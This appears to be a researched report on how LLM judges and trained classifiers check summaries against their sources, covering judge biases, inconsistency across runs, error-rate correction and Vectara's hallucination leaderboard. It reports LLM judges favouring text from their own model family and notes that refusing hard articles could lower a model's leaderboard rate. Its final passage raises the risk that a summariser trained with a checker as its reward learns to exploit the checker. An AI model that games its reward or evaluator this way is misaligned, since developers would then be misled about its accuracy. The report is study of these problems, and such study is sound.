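The trained splitter picks out the part of a sentence that evidence could confirm or refute, rewrites it so that it makes sense alone, notes relations such as cause and time, and then splits it. It learned this from examples by the 405-billion-parameter Llama, followed by reinforcement learning that rewarded the right format, correct verdicts from MiniCheck and well-formed facts. A version trained without the examples or the reward for well-formed facts produced fewer, coarser facts and did worse than the untrained model on a set of whole answers.

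Splitting a text too little also causes problems. Magomere and colleagues ran an earlier method, DyDecomp, with a different checker, and it produced fewer than two pieces per text. On long answers from Microsoft's Copilot, this combination accepted 94% of the supported answers but caught only 8% of the unsupported ones.

The 71.37% average combines very different results for short and long texts. On the two sets of whole answers, the trained splitter's balanced accuracy was only about 56%, not far above chance. Some of those failures may come from the search for evidence, because the system had to find its sources on the web, whereas a summary checker already has the source. None of the six sets contains summaries. The main comparison also doesn't include leaving the text whole, which worked better than splitting it for this same MiniCheck model when Tamber and colleagues tested it on summaries.

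### Grading severity

A classifier's score doesn't measure how serious an error is. A score of 0.02 means the classifier assigns a very low probability to the source supporting the claim, but the error could be a misspelt name or a wrong drug dose.

FaithBench offers a direct test of grading, because Bao and colleagues had annotators label benign additions separately from unwanted errors. These are FaithJudge's verdicts when Tamber and colleagues let it choose among three labels:

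| Human label | Judge: consistent | Judge: benign | Judge: unwanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent (203) | 179 | 4 | 20 |
| Benign (84) | 51 | 10 | 23 |
| Questionable (67) | 28 | 13 | 26 |
| Unwanted (396) | 84 | 18 | 294 |

The judge seldom identified benign additions. To identify one, it has to detect that a detail is missing from the article and also correctly judge the detail to be true. It apparently failed at the first step, since it labelled most of the benign summaries consistent. This fits the finding that LLMs overlook unsupported details that match facts learned in training.

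FaithJudge's "benign" label was also unsafe to act on, because 18 of the 45 summaries that received it contained unwanted errors. Adding the label also made the judge worse at detecting unwanted errors. It correctly labelled 294 of the 396 summaries that contained them, but had caught 322 when it had only two labels. Tamber and colleagues therefore use FaithJudge only for two-way verdicts.

How much a checker needs a benign label, for details that are unsupported but may be true, depends on the task. In RAGTruth, Niu and colleagues tagged 29% of the faulty spans in answers to questions as possibly true, but only 8% of those in summaries. Treating every unsupported detail in a summary as an error would therefore rarely reject a true one.

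## Which biases are peculiar to LLM judges?

Four traits of an LLM judge can distort its verdicts: its knowledge of the world, its own writing style, its sensitivity to everything in its prompt, and the randomness usually involved in generating its output. Small classifiers have fewer of these traits, but their training labels often come from an LLM that has all four.

### Knowledge that the source lacks

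The tests on FaithBench and DeFacto showed that LLM judges tend to overlook details that are true but absent from the source. Their own knowledge can also lead them to reject an answer that the supplied text supports.

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Judging Against the Reference*, using 13 judges and questions from four datasets. Each judge received a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and had to decide whether the candidate was correct according to the reference. For half of the test, the researchers replaced the reference with a wrong answer. For example, if the correct answer to a question about a goalkeeper is Gianluigi Buffon but the reference has been changed to Jens Lehmann, the judge should accept "Lehmann" and reject "Buffon".

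These are the accuracies of five of the judges on science questions with swapped reference answers. A random swap replaces the reference with the answer to another question, and a plausible swap replaces it with a believable wrong answer. With the original references, all five judges scored above 91%.

| Judge | Random swap | Plausible swap |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 36.2% | 78.8% |
| Qwen 3 (30B) | 49.3% | 72.6% |
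| Qwen 3 (30B), reasoning version | 85.2% | 95.7% |
| GPT-4o | 49.8% | 77.1% |
| GPT-5 | 95.3% | 98.1% |

Most of the errors were rejections of answers that matched the swapped reference. But a judge that rejected every answer would still score 50%, so Llama 3.3 must also have accepted at least 28% of the answers that contradicted the reference, presumably because they matched facts it had learned in training.

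Two further experiments support the explanation that the judges' own knowledge causes the loss. When the new reference was the judge's own wrong answer, the loss almost disappeared, so the judges could follow the instruction when it didn't conflict with their own answers. Swapping in a famous person's name caused a larger loss than swapping in an obscure person's.

Step-by-step reasoning, worked examples and more detailed instructions did not solve the problem, and larger models were not consistently better. Lee and colleagues call this a fundamental limitation of LLM judges, but their results are more encouraging. With random swaps, the reasoning version of Qwen 3 lost 13% to 28% as much accuracy as the ordinary version, depending on the dataset, and GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 points. The problem is probably smaller in current models than in GPT-4o.

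The test used short reference answers, so it is only indirect evidence about summaries. The closest equivalent in summarization is a news article about something that has changed since the judge was trained, such as a new record or a new head of government. A judge might reject a correct summary of that article as false.

Even an ordinary question can bring out this knowledge. Kumar and colleagues had a judge check answers without the source. It wrongly flagged 54% of the correct answers when given the question as well, compared with 20% when given only the answer. They suggest that the question prompted the judge to generate its own answer and compare the given one with it, but the two prompts also differed in wording.

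A classifier with a few hundred million parameters encodes much less knowledge of the world than an LLM judge, so it has less to confuse with the source. Training can reduce the problem further. MiniCheck's data gives the same claim different labels depending on the passage, so a model can't get both labels right based only on whether the claim is true.

TrueTeacher's student is more exposed, because it was trained on a very large LLM's labels, which tended to be lenient. If the teacher accepted some details because they matched facts it had learned in training, the student may have learned to accept any plausible detail. That would be the easiest pattern for it to learn, since it has learned fewer facts than the teacher and can't separate true additions from false ones as well. This is an inference, because Gekhman and colleagues didn't sort the teacher's errors by cause.

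Replacing the LLM with a model that only judges entailment doesn't solve the problem for summaries either. Kumar and colleagues built a checker from a small NLI model that links each claim to evidence in the source. On RAGTruth it found 92.7% of the marked errors, about as many as an LLM judge (91.5%), with a quarter fewer false alarms. On summaries, which paraphrase more, its balanced accuracy was 52.2%, barely above chance.

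### Text by the judge's own family

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) argued in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* that LLMs prefer their own text and that this preference is linked to their ability to recognise it. Another proposed cause is familiarity, since LLM judges tend to rate text higher when they find it more predictable, and a model's own text is very predictable to it.

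Panickssery and colleagues measured the preference by comparing a judge's scores for its own text with its scores for other models' text. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, object that a model which really does write better summaries would look biased on this measure. They therefore added human ratings. Nine LLMs responded to 596 prompts, 200 of which used news articles from the XSum and CNN/DailyMail datasets. Three trained raters scored every response on six qualities, including faithfulness to the input, and the same nine LLMs then scored them all. In simplified form, the analysis fits this equation:

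judge's score = a + b × human score + c (if the judge wrote the text) + d (if another model in its family did)

The values of a and b differ between judges to account for some being stricter than others. Self-preference is c, which is how much higher a judge scores its own text than equally good text from an unrelated model.

GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet both favoured their own text, and the GPT and Claude judges also favoured other models in their families. Llama 3 8B marked its own text down. The effects were small, around 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the models' average scores were close enough that effects of this size could change their ranking.

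Most of this evidence concerns general quality. Results on faithfulness alone were mixed. Mistral Large showed more self-preference on faithfulness than on other qualities, while Llama 3 8B rated its own outputs especially harshly. Most judges showed less self-preference on summaries than on open-ended questions. The human scores used for comparison were also unreliable, with an average Krippendorff's alpha of only 0.28.

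FACTS Grounding offers more direct evidence, because its judges decide whether a response is fully supported by a document. Jacovi and colleagues used three judges from different companies and averaged the share of responses that each accepted. They found that models rated their own responses 3.23% higher on average. These are the acceptance rates for the three models that were both judges and contestants, averaged over the public and private halves of the benchmark:

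| Responses by | Gemini 1.5 Pro as judge | GPT-4o as judge | Claude 3.5 Sonnet as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 90.0% | 74.6% | 83.6% |
| GPT-4o | 87.4% | 73.8% | 78.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.4% | 73.3% | 85.0% |

On average, the judges in this table scored their own responses about two points higher than each judge's strictness and each contestant's average score would predict. Much of that gap comes from Claude, the only judge to rank Claude's responses above Gemini's. The judges differed far more in strictness, with Gemini's acceptance rate about 15 percentage points higher than GPT-4o's. Changing the judge would therefore alter a published score much more than removing self-preference would.

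Averaging three judges reduces the effect of any one judge's bias towards its own model family to a third. It was also fair to the nine models on the first leaderboard, because each had exactly one judge from its own family. But according to *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), the second version uses only two judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, so Claude and Grok models have no judge from their own families. If each judge favours its family by two points, Gemini and GPT models gain one point over Claude and Grok models.

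The judges' ordinary mistakes matter more than this. *The FACTS Leaderboard* compares the judges with human labels on 320 responses, and its figures are enough to reconstruct the counts. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 83% of the accurate responses and rejected 49% of the inaccurate ones. GPT-5 was stricter, accepting 73% and rejecting 68%.

Developers who have human scores can estimate a judge's self-preference with Spiliopoulou and colleagues' equation and subtract it. Without human scores, the simplest precaution is to use a judge from a different model family than the summariser. This may also reduce errors unrelated to self-preference, because a model that misread a passage when summarising it could easily misread it again when checking the summary.

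TrueTeacher's student and MiniCheck don't write summaries, so they have no text of their own to favour. Decision models such as Clef and Nimble are less clear-cut, because they are retrained versions of Qwen and might favour Qwen's style. A classifier could also learn to treat a model family's style as a sign of support if its teacher belonged to that family and labelled the family's summaries too generously. TrueTeacher largely avoids this, because its teacher labelled summaries by T5 models. GPT-4 both wrote and checked many of MiniCheck's examples, but supported and unsupported examples are paired, so style is a poor clue to the label.

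### Labels, length and confident tone

LLM judges can also react to information about a summary that has nothing to do with its content. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, asked five small LLMs which of two summaries of a document was better overall. In most of the experiments, both summaries were paraphrases with the same content by the same LLM, so neither deserved to win. The researchers varied what the judge learned about where the summaries came from:

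| Condition | Labels on the two summaries |
|---|---|
| Blind | None |
| Truth | The correct labels, "LLM" or traditional software |
| Flip | The same labels, swapped |
| Placebo | A credible badge that carries no information |
| Reveal-after | Swapped labels first, then the correct ones |

They also compared three ways of prompting the judge. In the first, the judge gave its verdict directly. In the second, it first assessed accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency. In the third, which they call Proof-Before-Preference, it had to write notes on each criterion with quotations from the texts. It could not change these notes, and it scored the summaries from them alone.

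These are the shares of verdicts that changed when the judge learned that the first labels were wrong:

| Judge | Direct verdict | Criteria first | Evidence fixed first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 (9B) | 85% | 80% | 22% |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 78% | 80% | 5% |
| Mistral (7B) | 76% | 76% | 8% |
| Qwen 2.5 (7B) | 83% | 82% | 18% |
| Zephyr (7B) | 82% | 80% | 15% |

Fixing the evidence first clearly made the verdicts more stable, but labels may not explain all of the instability. No condition included a second verdict without new labels, so some judges may have changed their verdicts just because they were asked again. Under the direct prompt, the judges almost never declared a tie, even without labels, whereas those that fixed their evidence first did so in 82% to 94% of cases. A forced choice between equal summaries can easily change when the judge is asked again.

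The results for single verdicts are also puzzling. With the direct prompt, verdicts under the "true" labels moved only towards the summary that the label favoured, but under the swapped labels they hardly moved at all. If both texts come from the same LLM, swapping the labels should reverse the effect. Tapwal and colleagues give no confidence intervals, so it is hard to tell how much of this is noise.

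They tested length by padding one summary with redundant text, and tone by rewriting one more assertively. With the direct prompt, each change raised the share of verdicts favouring the altered summary by 4 to 11 percentage points. Asking for criteria first increased the effect to 8 to 14 points, perhaps because the judge could count padding as completeness. Fixing the evidence first reduced it to 2 points or less.

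All of these were judgements of general quality. Bias towards length may be weaker in ordinary use. Spiliopoulou and colleagues also found that LLM judges gave longer responses higher scores, but the link essentially disappeared once they took human scores into account, because the longer responses in their data were mostly better. A preference for length would be more harmful when judging factual consistency, because a longer summary usually contains more claims that could be wrong.

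Tone is harder to separate from content. If an article says that engineers suspect cracks in a bridge, a summary that says the bridge has cracks is more confident than the article and unsupported by it, so a judge that rewards confidence would reward the error.

Some prompts ask the judge for a quotation only after it has given its label. In the templates that Jacovi and colleagues tested for FACTS Grounding, the judge labels each sentence as supported or not, then gives its reason and its quotation. The evidence can then only justify a label the judge has already chosen. Moving the quotation ahead of the label would be easy to test.

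Labels stating a summary's origin can't bias classifiers such as TrueTeacher's student, because their input contains only the document and the text to check. Length, tone or shared wording can still affect them. A classifier's teacher can't pass on a bias from origin labels that were never in its input, but it could pass on a bias towards confident wording by wrongly marking confidently worded summaries as "consistent" in the training data.

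### What happens inside a judge

The judges' explanations also changed with the labels, so they are poor evidence of how the judges reached their verdicts. In *Beyond Scores*, Vasava and Jiang (2026) examined the internal computation of Themis and Prometheus, two LLMs already fine-tuned to rate text from 1 to 5. Themis is based on Llama 3 8B and Prometheus on Mistral 7B. Each has 32 layers, which process the text one after another.

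GPT-4o planted a single error in each summary, such as a wrong name, a wrong number or a misspelling. The researchers ran the judge on the original and the altered summary, then repeated the altered run with some of the internal values copied from the original run. In one version of the test, they calculated the effect of copying values at a given layer and word as

effect = (rating after copying − rating of altered summary) / (rating of original − rating of altered summary)

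An effect of 1 means copying those values fully restored the original rating, so they carried the influence of the error, while 0 means they carried none of it.

In both models, the first few layers registered the error at the altered word. Layers around the middle passed this information to the end of the prompt, where the model writes its rating, and later layers turned the information into a number. The rating became clear only at layer 26 in Themis and layer 25 in Prometheus. At least in the cases studied, the ratings therefore depended on the specific error and not just on the general look of the summary.

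The size of the penalty is less reassuring. Themis typically gave a 2 to summaries with a wrong name or a reversed meaning, and a 3 to those with a wrong number or date. It also gave a 3 for a misspelling. Someone who used these ratings to find factual errors would struggle to distinguish a wrong death toll from a typing mistake. The ratings were meant to cover overall quality, so the problem is partly that they are being used to check consistency.

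Vasava and Jiang traced only the planted errors that changed the judge's rating, so their account doesn't explain why a judge accepts a true detail that the source lacks. They found that fine-tuning builds on abilities that an LLM already has. Information followed a similar route through the original Llama 3 8B, and its rating settled two layers later than Themis's, but only about 39% of the planted errors changed its rating.

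### Different verdicts on the same summary

An LLM usually samples each word from a set of likely ones, so the same prompt can produce different verdicts. Haldar and Hockenmaier ran three judges three times each on SummaC and used Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect agreement) to measure how closely each judge's verdicts matched across runs.

| Judge | Alpha across runs | Balanced accuracy, one run | Majority of three runs | No sampling |
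|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 0.33 | 59.1% | 61.4% | 58.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled into Qwen) | 0.63 | 69.8% | 72.3% | 69.3% |
| Qwen 3 (32B) | 0.79 | 79.4% | 80.6% | 79.2% |

If a judge gives both labels equally often, these alphas mean two runs disagree on about 34%, 19% and 11% of the summaries. These percentages would be lower if one label were more common. Extra runs didn't change the alphas noticeably, and neither worked examples nor step-by-step reasoning improved them.

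Taking the majority of three runs added one to three points. If the runs' errors were independent, the gain for Qwen 3 would have been nearly ten points, because two of the three runs would rarely be wrong about the same summary. Most of its errors evidently recur across runs, so voting can't correct them. An alpha of 0.79 is therefore weak evidence of accuracy, since a judge that missed the same wrong date in every run would look perfectly reliable.

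The other obvious remedy is to turn sampling off, so that the model always picks its most likely word. Haldar and Hockenmaier conclude that this improves consistency but lowers accuracy. But the losses were 0.7 points or less, no more than one standard deviation of the scores from single runs, so accuracy may not really fall. Turning sampling off looks reasonable for someone who needs repeatable verdicts and can't run the model several times.

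Verdicts on consistency seem steadier than judgements of general quality. When the same three models compared chatbot conversations, their alphas were only 0.27, 0.51 and 0.56. All three are open-weight models and none is a current frontier model, so the best judges of late 2026 are probably steadier than these figures suggest.

An LLM judge can also contradict itself. Wang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *TrustJudge*, had LLMs rate chatbot responses one at a time and compare them in pairs. For Llama 3.1 70B, the ratings conflicted with the direct comparison in 23.3% of cases. In 15.2% of small groups of responses, the comparisons conflicted with one another, for example when the judge preferred A to B, B to C and C to A.

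They blame coarse ratings and ties. Two responses of different quality can both get a 4, and a judge may call A equal to B and B equal to C but still prefer A to C. This last pattern isn't always a mistake, because two small differences can add up to a noticeable one. They have the judge rate on a finer scale, such as 1 to 100, and average the possible ratings, weighted by probability. For comparisons, they add up the judge's probabilities for both orders of presentation. These changes reduced the two rates to 14.9% and 4.4%. These were general quality ratings, and the second problem doesn't arise when a judge accepts or rejects one summary at a time.

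Trained classifiers mostly avoid both kinds of inconsistency. TrueTeacher's student calculates a probability without sampling, so the same input should get the same score, and ranking summaries by a single number can't produce a circular ranking. Jev, a decision model, is nearly as consistent, changing only a few verdicts on a repeat run. Random variation in a teacher's verdicts does enter the training labels, but the experiment with corrupted TrueTeacher labels showed that it does little harm there.

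### Long sources

Long documents are a problem for both LLM judges and trained classifiers, for somewhat different reasons. Classifiers often can't process the whole text, and Jacovi and colleagues cite short input limits as a weakness of specialised classifiers. Their benchmark includes documents of up to 32,000 tokens.

An LLM judge can usually accept the whole document but may not use it well. Kumar and colleagues found that showing a judge the source, which helped greatly on LLM-AggreFact, raised balanced accuracy only from 68.9% to 70.0% on summaries of long documents. They suggest that the judge couldn't use a source of that length. The choice of test may also partly explain the small gain, because a judge that scores 68.9% without the source must be finding signs of error in the summary itself, which left less for the source to add.

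Irrelevant text alone makes a judge moderately worse at finding errors. When Kumar and colleagues hid the right source for an answer among two to ten unrelated documents, the share of marked errors that the judge found fell by 2 to 5 percentage points. A developer can avoid this by selecting the relevant passages first. This worked well on RAGTruth's answers, but on another set of summaries it lowered balanced accuracy from 69.2% to 68.0%.

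Selecting the wrong text is much worse. When given a source that belonged to a different question, the judge made 20.9 false complaints per error-free answer, compared with 7.5 with the right source and 12.4 with none. It also found more of the real errors than without a source, but only because it objected to more of the text. A sudden rise in rejections may therefore mean that the software is sending the judge the wrong documents.

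Hobbs and Hinson found that decision models also lose accuracy on long sources. If an LLM misses evidence in long documents, a classifier trained on its labels could inherit the weakness, because it would learn from wrong labels even if it could process the whole text.

### Languages other than English

There is less evidence on other languages, and it comes from translation. Kumar and colleagues tested a judge on translations in which professionals had already marked the errors. In the two language pairs with English as the source, the judge found 7 to 11 percentage points fewer of the errors when it was shown the English text. They think the source made the judge focus on whether the meaning had carried over into a language it handles less well. The same could happen with a German summary of an English report, but many translation errors concern grammar or style, which a consistency check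 ignores.

Trained classifiers have this problem too. TrueTeacher's student model is for English only, and the multilingual version improved on its baseline in most languages but not all. The multilingual version's labels also came from an LLM, which probably made more mistakes in its weaker languages. Users who check summaries in other languages need labelled examples in each one, because an LLM judge's or classifier's score in English is a poor guide to its accuracy in other languages.

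## What goes wrong when a checker is used to rank or train summarisers?

Developers rank summarisers by the share of their output that a checker flags, and some train summarisers to lower that share. Both uses add up thousands of verdicts, so the checker's random mistakes partly cancel out. Its systematic mistakes don't, and training can teach a summariser to exploit them.

### Similar scores, different claims

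Godbole and Jia (2025), in *Verify with Caution*, compared two LLM judges, GPT-4-turbo and GPT-3.5-turbo, with three trained classifiers, Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B and two smaller MiniCheck models. They tested all five on the development split of LLM-AggreFact, dividing RAGTruth by its four kinds of source to give 14 datasets in total. GPT-4-turbo and Bespoke-MiniCheck had almost the same average balanced accuracy, 76.9% and 76.7%.

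The two checkers often flagged different claims as unsupported. For each dataset, Godbole and Jia divided the number of claims that both checkers flagged by the number that at least one flagged. If each checker flags 15 claims and 10 of these are the same, the overlap is 10/20, or 50%. The measured overlap was below 50% on five of the 14 datasets and below 65% on nine. A developer who reads the flagged claims to learn what a summariser gets wrong could therefore reach different conclusions depending on the checker. The overlap was lower on datasets with few errors, probably because false alarms make up more of the flagged claims there.

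Checkers with equal balanced accuracy can also tend towards opposite errors. On ExpertQA, a set of long answers to experts' questions, GPT-4-turbo accepted 68% of the supported claims and rejected 53% of the unsupported ones, while Bespoke-MiniCheck accepted 53% and rejected 67%. Neither checker was always the stricter one. Both were very lenient on CNN/DailyMail summaries, where GPT-4-turbo accepted 98% of the consistent summaries and Bespoke-MiniCheck accepted 94%, but each rejected only about 30% of the inconsistent ones.

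These tendencies strongly affect estimates of how often a summariser makes mistakes. On TofuEval's broadcast interviews, GPT-4-turbo and the RoBERTa version of MiniCheck had nearly the same balanced accuracy, 68.5% and 68.8%. But for one of the summarisers, the share of summaries with at least one unsupported sentence was 49% according to the human labels, 19% according to GPT-4-turbo and 79% according to MiniCheck. The gap was smaller for single sentences, where GPT-4-turbo flagged 6% and MiniCheck flagged 31%, against 19% in the human labels. It was wider for whole summaries because one flagged sentence is enough to fail a summary.

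### Copied wording and divided documents

All five checkers appeared to be influenced by shared wording. Godbole and Jia measured overlap as the share of a claim's adjacent word pairs that also appear in the document. In the invented Tarnbury article, engineers found cracks "in two of the bridge's six supports". Changing "two" to "three" makes that sentence false but leaves 9 of its 11 word pairs intact. A correct paraphrase, "Inspections had turned up damage to a third of the structure's columns", shares only one pair with the article ("of the").

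The checkers tended to accept unsupported claims that had high overlap with the source and reject supported claims that had low overlap. On summaries and long answers, they caught only about half of the unsupported claims with the highest overlap.

This pattern doesn't prove that the checkers rely on overlap, because a single changed word is hard for anyone to spot, and a heavy paraphrase often needs an inference that careful readers would dispute. An experiment in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?* (Ramprasad and Wallace, 2024) comes closer to showing a cause. Godbole and Jia report its finding that people can raise checkers' scores with edits that leave a claim's meaning unchanged, and so make it no better supported.

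Long documents cause a different error. Checkers with short input limits split the document into chunks and accept a claim only if a single chunk supports it. Suppose the Tarnbury article were much longer, with the council's vote in one chunk and the bus diversion in another. The checker would reject the sentence "Buses will use Canal Road during the repairs that the council approved on Monday", even though the article as a whole supports it.

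Godbole and Jia isolated this effect by running Bespoke-MiniCheck twice, once on whole documents and once on chunks of about 500 words. These are the results for documents longer than that:

| Dataset | Supported claims accepted: whole | In chunks | Unsupported claims rejected: whole | In chunks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WiCE (Wikipedia claims) | 84.4% | 63.3% | 86.5% | 90.6% |
| TofuEval, council meetings | 90.6% | 82.0% | 63.7% | 69.6% |
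| TofuEval, interviews | 91.6% | 83.8% | 52.5% | 60.2% |
| CNN/DailyMail summaries | 92.3% | 83.0% | 24.4% | 37.8% |

Chunking made the checker stricter about all claims, which raised its balanced accuracy on the CNN/DailyMail summaries from 58.4% to 60.4% because it had been too lenient before. But the extra rejections fell mostly on claims whose wording comes from distant parts of the document. Where chunking separated the words that matched a claim, more than 10% of verdicts changed to "unsupported" on 8 of 11 datasets, while fewer than 5% changed the other way on every dataset. A summariser that combines facts from across a report will therefore look worse under a chunking checker than one that summarises a single paragraph.

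### From flagged claims to an error rate

The share of claims that a checker flags is not the share that are unsupported, but the two are related in a simple way. Let u be the true share of unsupported claims and q the share that the checker flags. The flagged claims are the unsupported ones that it catches plus the supported ones that it wrongly rejects:

q = u × TNR + (1 − u) × (1 − TPR)

TPR and TNR are the true-positive and true-negative rates. Solving for u gives

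u = (q − (1 − TPR)) / (TPR + TNR − 1)

Suppose a checker accepts 90% of supported claims and rejects 67% of unsupported ones, which is about what Hobbs and Hinson measured for their two decision models. If it flags 15% of a summariser's claims, the share that is actually unsupported is about 8.8%. The checker would flag 10% even if every claim were supported, so we subtract 10% from 15% and divide by 0.57, the difference between the flag rates for unsupported and supported claims (0.67 − 0.10).

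A second checker accepts 80% of supported claims and rejects 77% of unsupported ones. Its balanced accuracy is also 78.5%, but it would flag 25% of the same claims. If two equally good summarisers were each tested with a different one of these checkers, the shares of their claims flagged would differ by ten percentage points.

The formula is fragile when errors are rare, because most of the flagged claims are then false alarms. With q at 15%, a true-positive rate of 86% instead of 90% lowers the estimate from 8.8% to 1.9%, and a rate of 94% raises it to 14.8%. Labelling 200 supported claims would leave the true-positive rate uncertain by roughly four percentage points either way. If the share of claims the checker flags is below its false-alarm rate, the formula gives a negative number, which Godbole and Jia replace with zero.

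They tried the correction on RAGTruth, which has responses from six LLMs. They measured Bespoke-MiniCheck's two rates on one LLM's labelled claims, used them to correct the flagged shares for the other five, and repeated this with each LLM in turn. They also tried two ways of changing the threshold instead. These are the average errors in the estimated rates, in percentage points:

| Responses | No correction | Formula | Threshold set to match the labelled error rate | Threshold set for the best balanced accuracy |
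|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/DailyMail summaries | 3.9 | 15.3 | 1.9 | 14.8 |
| Recent news summaries | 3.0 | 10.5 | 2.3 | 10.2 |
| Answers to questions | 14.4 | 7.2 | 3.4 | 20.2 |
| Descriptions of businesses | 15.4 | 26.9 | 6.0 | 19.3 |

The formula helped only with the answers to questions. Its worst failures came from measuring the checker's true-positive and true-negative rates (TPR and TNR) on an LLM that made hardly any mistakes. Only 0.8% of GPT-3.5-turbo's claims about CNN/DailyMail articles were unsupported, and calibrating on it made the estimates for the other LLMs wrong by 65.6 points on average. With so few errors, the measured TNR is very unreliable. If the checker happens to miss most of them, TPR + TNR − 1 is close to zero, and dividing by it produces absurd estimates.

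Calibrating on the four LLMs with more errors worked better. On the CNN/DailyMail summaries, the average error was about 2 points, compared with nearly 4 without correction. On the recent news summaries, the formula still made the estimates worse, raising the average error from 2.8 points to 4.9, because the uncorrected estimates were already close. The correction therefore needs a labelled sample with a fair number of unsupported claims. It also assumes that the checker's two rates are the same for the new summariser as for the one in the sample.

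For checkers that give a score, a better method was to choose the threshold at which the share of flagged claims equals the share that people labelled unsupported, so that missed errors and false alarms cancel out. This reduced the average error for all four kinds of response. Choosing the threshold with the best balanced accuracy increased the average error for all four, because catching a few more rare errors also causes many false alarms. The best threshold for judging individual claims can therefore be a bad one for estimating rates.

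### Which summariser is better?

The rates at which a checker accepts supported claims and rejects unsupported ones differ between summarisers, partly because some summarisers copy more than others. If both rates were the same for every summariser, the checker's ranking would be right even without a correction, since a larger flagged share would always mean more errors. Suppose one summariser mostly copies, another rewords, and 8.8% of each one's claims are unsupported. The checker accepts 95% of the copier's supported claims and rejects 60% of its unsupported ones, compared with 85% and 70% for the rewording summariser. Balanced accuracy is the same for both, but the checker flags about 10% of the copier's claims and 20% of the other's.

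Godbole and Jia tested rankings by comparing summarisers and other text generators in pairs. For each pair, they used a standard statistical test to see whether error rates differed significantly according to the human labels, then ran the same test on the checker's verdicts. They counted a pair as misordered if the two tests disagreed, which includes cases where the checker found a difference between two equally good systems and cases where it missed a real difference.

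On eight datasets, GPT-4-turbo reportedly misordered 26% of the pairs on average and Bespoke-MiniCheck 20%, although the results given for each dataset average to 23% for Bespoke-MiniCheck. Across all 93 pairs, GPT-4-turbo got 24 wrong and Bespoke-MiniCheck got 20 wrong, a difference too small to show that either is better. In 14 of its 24 mistakes, GPT-4-turbo found a difference that the human labels don't support. On the four summary datasets alone, GPT-4-turbo got 10 of 42 pairs wrong and Bespoke-MiniCheck got 7 wrong.

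Neither checker rated a significantly worse system as significantly better, and the RoBERTa version of MiniCheck did so once. When only the order of the systems counts, though, GPT-4-turbo did better. On six datasets with six systems each, it put about one pair in 12 in the wrong order, compared with one in six for Bespoke-MiniCheck.

Checkers can also exaggerate the gap between strong and weak models. On recent news, GPT-4-turbo flagged 20.1% of the claims by the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 as unsupported, but only 11.1% of all its claims were. For GPT-3.5-turbo, the flagged share was 1.7% and the unsupported share was 0.8%. An LLM judge's preference for models from its own family could widen such gaps further.

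These tests treat the human labels as correct, so some of the misordered pairs may reflect annotators' mistakes. They also use checkers from 2024. Godbole and Jia advise anyone comparing two systems' error rates to check a sample of the verdicts on each system by hand. Checking only one wouldn't reveal whether the checker treats them differently.

### Vectara's leaderboard

Vectara ranks LLMs with its own trained classifier, HHEM. Each LLM summarises the same articles, and the published "hallucination rate" is the share of its summaries that HHEM scores below 0.5.

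Vectara's leaderboard has changed its checker and its articles since 2023. Tamber and colleagues describe how it began with HHEM-1.0-open and later used HHEM-2.1-open, on about 1,000 articles with a median length of 217 words. In August 2025 the lowest hallucination rate on those articles was 0.6%, according to the copy in Ecosyste.ms' *Hallucination Leaderboard*. Vectara switched to a new set of more than 7,700 articles because the leading models had become hard to tell apart. The new set includes law, medicine and technical manuals, and some articles run to 32,000 tokens. DEV.co's *hallucination-leaderboard* lists the current checker as HHEM-2.3, a commercial version.

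Rates rose sharply when the new version opened. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest rate, 3.3%, while GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 were all above 10%, and the newly released Gemini 3 Pro had 13.6%. Vectara attributes the rise to longer and harder articles. That is probably the main reason, but the checker also changed, so the old and new rates can't be compared.

Newer models have not consistently done better since then. Hobbs and Hinson report that on 22 October 2026, the newest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI had rates between 6.5% and 19.2%. GPT-4.1, from April 2025, had a lower rate than all four, at 5.6%. Gemini 4 Argon had a rate of 12.1%, compared with 7.0% for the older Gemini 2.5 Pro.

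Chance explains little of these differences, since a rate of 10% across 7,700 articles has a margin of error of about 0.7 points. A larger uncertainty is how each LLM's style affects HHEM's verdicts. Vectara's announcement gives no true-positive or true-negative rate for the commercial checker, so readers can't use it to correct the published rates. A low rate does limit false alarms. HHEM flagged only 3.3% of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's summaries, so it wrongly rejected at most 3.3% of them. But if it missed half of the inconsistent summaries, the true rate could be as high as 6.6%.

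Summary length could also affect the ranking, because the checker judges each summary as a whole. If one sentence in 200 is unsupported, about 2% of four-sentence summaries contain an error, compared with nearly 10% of twenty-sentence ones. The prompt limits summaries to a fifth of the article's length, so summaries of long articles can still vary widely in length. Vectara publishes each LLM's average summary length, so readers can at least look for this effect.

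Refusals could also help an LLM, since the rate covers only the articles it summarises. If an LLM would make errors on 10% of all articles, including half of the hardest 5%, refusing that hardest 5% would lower its rate to 7.9%. Vectara also publishes an answer rate, and its chart of the 25 best models left out any LLM that answered less than 95% of the time.

Different checkers can rank the same LLMs differently. The *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) gives hallucination rates from FaithJudge, the LLM judge that sees annotated examples from the same article. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate was 6.65% and GPT-4.1's was 11.94%, but GPT-4.1 is ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro on Vectara's current leaderboard. The articles and tasks differ, so this doesn't show that either ranking is wrong, but it does suggest that a gap of one or two points on Vectara's leaderboard is a weak reason to choose one LLM over another.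 A gap of ten points more likely reflects a real difference, though length and style could account for part of it.

### Training a summariser to please a checker

In reinforcement learning, a model writes many outputs, a reward function scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Using a checker as the reward function should produce more consistent summaries, but it also rewards anything else that raises the checker's score.

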